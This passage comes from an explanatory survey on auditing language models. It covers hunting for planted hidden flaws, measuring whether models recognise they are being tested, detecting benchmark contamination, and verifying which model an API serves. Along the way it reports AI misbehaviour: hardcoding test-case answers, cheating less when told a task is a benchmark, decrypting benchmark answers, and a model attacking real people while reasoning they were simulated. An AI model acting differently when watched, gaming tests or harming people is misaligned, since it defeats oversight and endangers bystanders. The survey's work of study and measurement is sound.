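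Altering activations for honesty was the worst of the five white-box tools, because it led many targets to admit to faults they didn't have. The others did better, but on average the five tools helped only with models in which the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. For that group, success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. It hardly changed for models given conversations and the weaker training. With the stronger training, it fell by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

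The best black-box tool beat every white-box tool, but this is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it first appears. That tool requires control over the exact text that goes into the model, which someone using a chat interface doesn't have. The nearest figure for an ordinary user is the 35.5% for chat alone. The investigator also couldn't fine-tune the targets or read their training data, two kinds of access that Casper and colleagues particularly recommend.

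The investigator's skill also limited the results. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, it never used the tool. In another case, the target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A white-box tool gave the investigator a good clue by picking out internal features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might get much more out of the same access, so the disappointing white-box result could be due to the limits of looking inside models, to Claude Haiku 4.5's limits as an investigator, or to some mix of the two.

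For particular flaws, the right tool made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with another white-box tool. With two of the assisted black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. These results slightly overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers had used this model while developing them.

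By contrast, none of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this lead and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

How the researchers had trained a model affected the investigator's success as much as any tool did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which combined example conversations with the stronger training. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points in the hardest group. Nobody knows which group a real flaw in a commercial model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small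 and readable part of the model, while a flaw that emerged throughout training might be spread much more widely.

All 56 models also had something to find, and the investigator's instructions included this fact. The 58% success rate with ten guesses therefore doesn't show how often the same investigator would accuse a harmless model. False accusations were the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game.

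### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

In all these games, the flaw remains present while the auditor looks for it. But a model that recognises it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave differently throughout the test. The proof about models that can detect tests explains why more conversations wouldn't show whether it does.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) kept the basic method but revised the details. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Its score for that transcript is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out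 of five gives 0.8.

Researchers usually summarize these scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools. On a newer set of 746 transcripts, Li and colleagues found values from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest value, and within each closed-model family the newest model did best.

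The measurement is more sensitive to method than those decimals suggest. Needham and colleagues chose questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and found that a fixed set can understate awareness by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. When six models judged transcripts from one another, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Overall, which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none.

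Li and colleagues advise using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test. An outsider evaluating an unreleased model will often have none. For such cases, Li and colleagues offer a statistical correction that recovers part of the difference.

The mix of transcripts is another reason for caution. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and many of the test chats were short questions and answers. A model could get part of its score by distinguishing an exam question from a long coding session. That is still a way of recognising tests, but a tester could remove this difference by writing more realistic ones.

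These experiments measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't measure whether it considers the possibility unprompted, which researchers usually judge from its written reasoning. UK AISI published results from pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of the tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, and the figure covers only one set of tests, so it isn't a general rate for the model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

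Written reasoning can also mislead in a more serious way. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that none of it is real.

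### What the internals add

A model may also recognise a test and write nothing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on models' activations from 200 real conversation prompts and 200 test prompts. The probes could separate the two kinds in every model, whatever its size or design. The researchers then looked for written signs of awareness in 3,000 samples from each of six models. More than 93.9% of each model's samples contained none, so someone who read only the answers would have concluded that these models almost never recognise a test.

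That conclusion could be wrong, but the probe results don't quite disprove it. Test questions and everyday requests differ in style, and activations will reflect that difference whether or not the model draws any conclusion from it. The probes could already separate the prompts to some degree in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, and it seems a stretch to say that a base model suspects it is being tested. But the probes separated the prompts significantly better after the first stage of assistant training, so something more than style may be involved.

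Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects what it does. In its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

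This is consistent with UK AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audits, readers need to know whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much.

A black-box tester can learn a little about how awareness of testing changes a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work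 very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Telling it the correct objective shifted success rates substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect one shifted them in the other. This experiment and peralice's may agree better than they appear to, because peralice's line mentioned behaviour and so revealed part of the objective.

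A black-box tester can only add a hint, however. If a model already suspects a test, the tester can't remove that suspicion to see what changes. A tester with access to activations can try. Li and colleagues cite three groups that found directions in a model's activations associated with awareness of a test, and changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them. This is the best example in the awareness research of what Casper and colleagues had in mind, since it lets a tester run the same test on the same model with less suspicion. The method still depends on finding the right direction. If the intervention also alters something else, such as the model's general caution, the tester may mistake the result of that change for an effect of awareness.

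Models that recognize a test don't always behave better in it. All six of OpenAI's models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests would have made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often named the wrong objective. Recognizing a test can also distort ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to search the web for obscure facts, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

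An outsider could use an ordinary API to repeat Hsu and Arnesen's experiment with the prompts. But repeating the comparison with real use would require OpenAI's records of what the models did for customers, and an outsider would need the company's permission to see them.

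## Test questions that leak into training data

If a model's training data included a test's questions, the model may score well because it has memorized the answers. This problem, called contamination, happens easily because developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are published. Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data included the test. Developers can search the data directly, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

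### OpenAI's search for leaks in GPT-3

Before training, Brown and colleagues looked for any run of 13 words that appeared in both a benchmark and the training text. They deleted each match along with about 200 characters around it, and discarded any document that the deletions cut into more than ten pieces. They ignored runs that matched more than ten documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. Because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books, so some overlaps stayed in the training text, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

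OpenAI estimated how much leaked test questions had raised GPT-3's scores. It marked a question as dirty if it shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words depending on the benchmark. It then compared the score on the remaining clean questions with the score on all of them. On TriviaQA, for example, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on all the questions and 71.3% on the clean ones. Scores on most benchmarks changed just as little, although more than half of the questions were dirty in a quarter of the benchmarks.

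The researchers marked two results with an asterisk because test questions may have leaked into the training data. On Winograd, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, the score fell from 88.6% to 86.2% when they removed questions that overlapped with the training text, and they found 132 of the puzzles in that text. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. But a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the removed questions were just easier.

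The team could not prove this, because clean and dirty questions may differ in difficulty, a problem that affects every comparison of this kind. The reading test DROP is an extreme case. About 93% of its questions were dirty, and GPT-3 scored 29.5 on the clean ones compared with 36.5 overall. The training text contained only the passages and none of the questions or answers, so the gap probably arose because the few clean questions were of a different sort, not because of serious contamination. The team left five other tests out of the paper because the training text contained nearly all of their content.

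### Who has reported overlap since

An outsider can't repeat this analysis without the training data, and most developers have published neither the data nor an analysis of their own. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Only nine models met the paper's minimum standard. Four had open training data, and five had overlap figures or a description of how the developer filtered the data. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted the developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and DeepSeek had no overlap analysis, and Google gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

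The count is now more than two years old, and every closed model in it has successors. It also measured only whether a developer had reported something meaningful, not whether the analysis was good. GPT-4 passed, for example. OpenAI had reported excellent results for it on problems from the programming site Codeforces and said there was no contamination, but someone later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Recent problems could be harder, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

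Even developers who search honestly for leaked test questions can miss many of them. Most still look for matching strings of text, which doesn't catch translated or paraphrased questions. They also define a match differently, so a 5% match rate at one company isn't comparable with 5% at another. The researchers tried to get developers to adopt a shared protocol. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed some interest, but few others had any incentive to join.

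### Writing a new test

The Codeforces comparison suggests a way to check for leaked questions without access to the training data. Researchers can give the model new questions of the same kind and see whether its score drops. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

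The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set, GSM1k, may be slightly easier.

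Some models still did worse on the new test, by up to 8 percentage points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while GPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no sign of a problem. Small drops are weak evidence of leakage because the two tests have different questions, so their results can't be compared question by question. For a model that scores around 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points.

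A drop doesn't prove that the questions leaked, either. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, which should be higher if the model had trained on it. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data is public, had trained on a few GSM8k problems but showed almost no drop. A developer can also overfit to a benchmark without training on it, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever checkpoint scores best.

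The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8k in 2024, so it is no longer a useful test of the best models. Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are regularly updated with recent questions, which models are less likely to have trained on. But each new model trains on more recent text, so the questions have to keep changing, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### Testing whether a model knows the order

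A new test can show that there is a problem with the old score but not what caused it. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used the order of the questions to look for direct evidence of a leak. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that hasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model that has may do so because it memorised which question follows which.

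In the simplest version, the auditor joins all the questions into one long text and gets the model's probability for it. The auditor then shuffles the questions m times and gets the probability of each shuffled version. If k of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

(k + 1)/(m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, a published order that beats all of them gives a p-value of 1%, and one that beats 94 of them gives 6%. An auditor who accuses a model only when the p-value is 5% or less will falsely accuse a clean model at most 5% of the time, however the model works inside, and few methods in this field offer such a guarantee.

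This version can't produce very small p-values without a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to split the file into around 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero. With this method, the guarantee holds only approximately, for large enough samples.

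The researchers tested the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten test sets in its training data. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, it became reliable at around four copies. It found little evidence of contamination in well-known open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The strongest result was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, but that is borderline given how many combinations of models and test sets the researchers tested.

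The guarantee covers only false positives, so a negative result proves very little. A model could have seen every question reworded or in a different order, and the test would miss it. The test also requires the original order of the questions to be arbitrary, and Oren and colleagues suspected that it wasn't in at least 14 of the 57 subject files of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The method needs word probabilities, which makes it a grey-box method despite the words "black box" in the paper's title. The biggest obstacle today is that the major providers increasingly withhold those probabilities.

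### Guessing from the model's confidence

Membership inference is an older method from privacy research for judging whether a text was in the training data by how well the model predicts it. The crudest version uses the average probability of the words. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least probable words, since a text that wasn't in the training data should contain a few to which the model assigns very low probability.

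These scores work poorly on language models, because some texts are easy to predict even if the model was not trained on them. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested them on 11 open models with known training data. In distinguishing datasets in the training data from other datasets, average probability had an AUROC of 0.59 and Min-K% had 0.60, little better than guessing. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that small changes in wording can also change the result.

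Newer methods therefore combine weak evidence from across a whole dataset. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of the leading methods under realistic conditions. Only 201 of the 335 yes-or-no verdicts (60%) were correct, compared with about half for random guessing.

LLM Dataset Inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of questions by comparing them with similar questions that it certainly wasn't trained on. With a good comparison set, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. But auditors usually have only the benchmark's own split into practice questions, which developers may train on, and test questions. The two sets can differ in style or difficulty, and those differences can produce false positives. The method wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 had been trained on the practice questions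 of both MMLU and DROP.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write the comparison set. When the small model learned from 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, its text was so unconvincing that only 12 of 32 verdicts were right. When it learned from almost the full training corpora, 23 of the 32 were right.

CoDeC shows the model a few other texts from the same dataset and checks whether they help it predict the next one. They should help if the dataset is new to the model, but they often make its predictions worse if it has memorised the dataset. In the experiment with 32 verdicts, CoDeC flagged every set, including the half that the models had never trained on. It can indicate roughly where a model's knowledge comes from, but not whether the model trained on the test questions or only the practice ones. The researchers ran all three methods with default settings,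 so careful tuning might improve the results.

Lau and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, adapted the idea behind CoDeC for auditors who can see only text. The auditor asks the model for the next word in a document twice, once given only the preceding text and once with three related documents from the same dataset placed before it. At most positions, the extra documents don't change the answer. The score is the share of changes that make the answer worse. In one patent from the training data, the extra documents corrected 2 words and introduced 11 errors, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 words and introduced 1 error, for a score of 0.09.

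Changes occur at only about 10% of positions, so the method saves money by concentrating on words that also appear in the related documents. Its average AUROC on the open models was 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier black-box method the researchers tried. However, they were comparing whole datasets, and the ones outside the training data were newer, so some of the difference could be due to date and style. They didn't try to separate a benchmark's test questions from its practice questions, which CoDeC failed to do.

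The method produced no usable results on five commercial models. It requires the model to continue a text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always replied as an assistant instead, producing the expected word about 1% of the time. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as text from 2026. This is partly because strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that extra documents barely change their predictions. The method also requires customers to write the beginning of the model's answer, which some providers no longer allow.

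An auditor who finds no contamination with these tools has learned little about the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the auditor's method and access.

### Planting leaks on purpose

Even if an auditor establishes that a test leaked, the score may still be roughly right, as it apparently was for most of GPT-3's benchmarks. To measure how much a leak raises scores, researchers have deliberately trained models on test questions.

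In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. They trained models of different sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of computing power.

| Model size | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
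|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of a question were enough to add 15 points or more to the scores of the two larger models. But developers now train most models for much longer than the standard amount, and models forget earlier questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of their smallest model and then continued with new text. After five times the standard amount of further training, even the questions with 144 copies gave no advantage. Some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same text instead.

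They found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to its training data raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After another 13% of its remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Based on the training settings, the researchers estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its data, though they couldn't test this directly.

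Two later projects mostly agree that models forget contaminated text as training continues. In *Hubble* (2025), models remembered planted texts best right after the last copy was inserted and then began to forget them. They also remembered texts inserted late in training better than those inserted early. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated Bordt and colleagues' experiment and also found forgetting, but the heaviest contamination may have had a lasting effect.

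Tests that require a written solution respond differently to leaked questions than multiple-choice tests do. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, to training data. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about the same as models trained on none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. The largest model had 344 million parameters, about the same size as one that gained 11 points from four copies of multiple-choice questions. The difference is probably because a model needs only a slight preference for the right option to choose it, but must reproduce a memorised solution from beginning to end without a mistake.

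The gain from this kind of memory vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank when the model chose its words more randomly. At 1,000 copies, raising this randomness from zero to a common setting cut the score by a factor of 40. An outsider could try the same thing if the API offers this setting. But these were tiny models that could hardly solve any of the problems without memorizing them, and a large model might learn something more general from a leaked solution.

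*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found leaks that do survive rewording. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing piece. Nothing in a task revealed which value was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. He fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the rest. For every task, one copy had therefore seen the answer and the other hadn't, and neither half could be easier than the other.

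Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed their structure. His models had learned which answer belonged to which task, and the rewritten tasks still had the same answers, whereas the models in the MATH experiment had memorised a long text. An auditor who rewords a benchmark and sees no drop in accuracy can therefore rule out only memorised text. The size of Singh's effect also depends partly on how strongly he applied the fine-tuning, so we can't use his figures to correct a real model's score.

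The timing of a leak probably matters more than whether it happened. A benchmark that leaked into the first weeks of a long training run may have no effect by the end, while the same questions in the last round of fine-tuning could raise the score a lot. An outsider usually can't tell the two cases apart.

### Leaks that come from testing

Evaluators can also cause the leak. To test a closed model, they have to send the questions to the company that runs it. The company may store the questions and train a later model on them, which Zhang, Klyman and colleagues list as one way that overlap between training and test data arises. Keeping a test off the web therefore protects it only partly. The makers of GSM1k thought providers typically don't train on such queries, but they set aside some finished problems they never sent to anyone. If a later model did much better on the problems they had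 sent than on those they had held back, that would suggest a leak.

A leak can also show up when a model solves something it shouldn't be able to solve. Anthropic reported that its models had suddenly improved at hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden string of text. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, the research organisation Transluce then found that Claude 3.5 had solved some broken exercises by producing memorised answers, which would have counted as successes if judged by the score alone.

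Models that can search the web can find test answers they never saw in training. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, identified the benchmark it was taking as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers during the test. A search of its training data would have found nothing wrong, and neither the ordering test nor membership inference is designed to catch this. Evaluators who run the agent themselves can block the relevant pages and read its searches afterwards, but people who have only the published score can't.

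## Checking which model a service is running

A score describes whatever system answered the questions. An outsider sees only the name in the API request, and the provider can change the system substantially while keeping that name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, new system prompts (standing instructions that users usually can't see), distillation and quantization as possible changes. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.

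The provider also decides how long a model may reason before it answers and which safety filters check the result, and both can change a score. A provider may have honest reasons for changing what it serves. As Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a provider under heavy load may send requests to another version that has spare capacity. A published result for "GPT-4" may then describe a mixture of versions that nobody else can reconstruct. Once the provider retires the model, no outsider can repeat the test.

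### Inferring size from scores

OpenAI's early API offered four models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI did not say how large they were, but it had published benchmark scores for eight sizes of GPT-3. In 2021 EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran some of the same benchmarks on the four API models and looked for the closest published scores. Each cell in this table gives the API model's score, followed by the published one.

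| API model | Closest size | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 51.6 / 54.3% | 52.9 / 52.1% | 43.4 / 43.6% | 70.5 / 70.2% |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 62.4 / 63.6% | 59.0 / 58.7% | 54.5 / 54.7% | 75.5 / 75.1% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5 / 70.3% | 65.6 / 64.5% | 68.5 / 67.4% | 77.9 / 78.0% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 74.8 / 76.2% | 70.2 / 70.2% | 78.1 / 78.9% | 80.4 / 81.0% |

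In LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage, and Winogrande consists of puzzles about pronouns. One benchmark would not have been enough, because Babbage was closer on PIQA to the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 75.6%, but eight points behind it on HellaSwag. EleutherAI called the match "pretty suggestive" but not ironclad, since its versions of the tasks differed slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI was probably still fine-tuning the models.

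The method worked because OpenAI had published scores for a family of models that it had trained in much the same way. Without such scores for comparison, a model's score is weak evidence of its size, because a well-trained small model can match a larger one.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two dated versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had labelled the versions, so the researchers were measuring how much an update can change a model rather than detecting an undisclosed update.

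In their best-known test, they asked each model whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance. The June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote out its steps, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4. It called nearly every number composite, which was correct for half the numbers in the test.

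Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires most of its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, and developers regularly adjust its behaviour with cheap fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may stop displaying an ability it still has.

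Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the prime-number test in the first version of the paper used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

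The later, balanced test, on which GPT-4 scored 84%, used much easier composites, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict this. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where only about one composite in twenty has no factor below 30 and about two thirds end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, and called every other number prime, would also score about 84%. GPT-4's score is therefore no evidence that it could test for primes in general, though it may not have used this shortcut.

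Another task in the paper supports the distinction between capability and behaviour. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step and count the "happy numbers", which are defined by a property of their digits, in a short interval. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Their figures imply that without the step-by-step instruction, it scored about 27% in March and 32% in June. The June version was therefore no worse at answering immediately, and it did badly because it answered immediately even when told to think step by step. Nobody showed whether a different prompt would have made it work step by step again.

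Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this distinction is little comfort to a customer whose software has stopped working. An evaluator can look for a prompt that restores the lost ability, but OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, which left little time to find one.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Benchmark scores are a crude way to identify a model, because two different models can get the same number of questions right. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

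The measure of similarity is simple. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let a be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, b the average for two answers from the service, and c the average for one answer from each. The distance between the two sets is then

a + b − 2c

If the models are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average but answers from different sources match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. To find out whether chance could produce this, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new sets and recalculate the distance, similar to the shuffling in the contamination test based on question order.

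A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against models the researchers had quantized or watermarked (altered so their text carries a hidden statistical mark). The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected swaps between different models every time, except within Meta's Llama family, where the power for some pairs was about 75%. It usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

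Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. They covered 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one company's service for one of four Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the originals themselves. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (35%) gave significantly different answers from the originals at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, when chance alone should have produced less than one such result. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed that they made changes of this kind.

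Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this in the paper, and they published their code and a million of the answers so others can check the result.

A failed test shows that the service's answers differ from the original model's, not that they are worse or that the company swapped the model to save money. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B gave less varied answers than the original, but a wrongly applied randomness setting could also cause this. The difference was about as large as that between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders can't run the original of a closed model, but they can compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. This may show that the service has changed, but not which model it was running to begin with.

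### Substitutions that are hard to detect

A provider who wants to cheat can make the substitution harder to detect by running a model similar to the one it sells. Cai and colleagues studied the most tempting case, in which a provider sells the full model and runs a quantized one. Classifiers trained to tell the two apart from their text were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had been right about 98% of the time for unrelated models. Benchmarks didn't help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% after quantization. Rare failures could still change even when the average score barely does.

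Asking the model to identify itself is even less reliable. Models can usually identify only their family and developer, not their size or numerical precision, and a hidden instruction can make them give another name.

Cai and colleagues also tried Model Equality Testing against a provider that sends only some requests to the quantized model. When 20% of requests went to that model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider. With smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version, much lower than the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. That median also covers watermarks and heavier quantization, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

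A more reliable solution requires the provider's help. Some processors include a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can prove to a user which code and weights it is running. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, using one reduced tokens per second by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it was handling one. The user has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. For a closed model, such a proof could at least show that the weights have not changed since last month, without revealing them. The main obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer these proofs.

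### Models bought from resellers

Some researchers buy access to models from unofficial resellers instead of the developer. These resellers serve customers in countries where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell, including China. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They identified 92 projects that used language-model APIs from two leading 2024 conferences, and 21 of them had used a shadow API. By tracing the services' web addresses to other projects, they found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

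Researchers audited three popular services between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with models the researchers ran themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the services that were running the advertised model. At that rate, the expected number of false alarms among 24 endpoints would be less than one.

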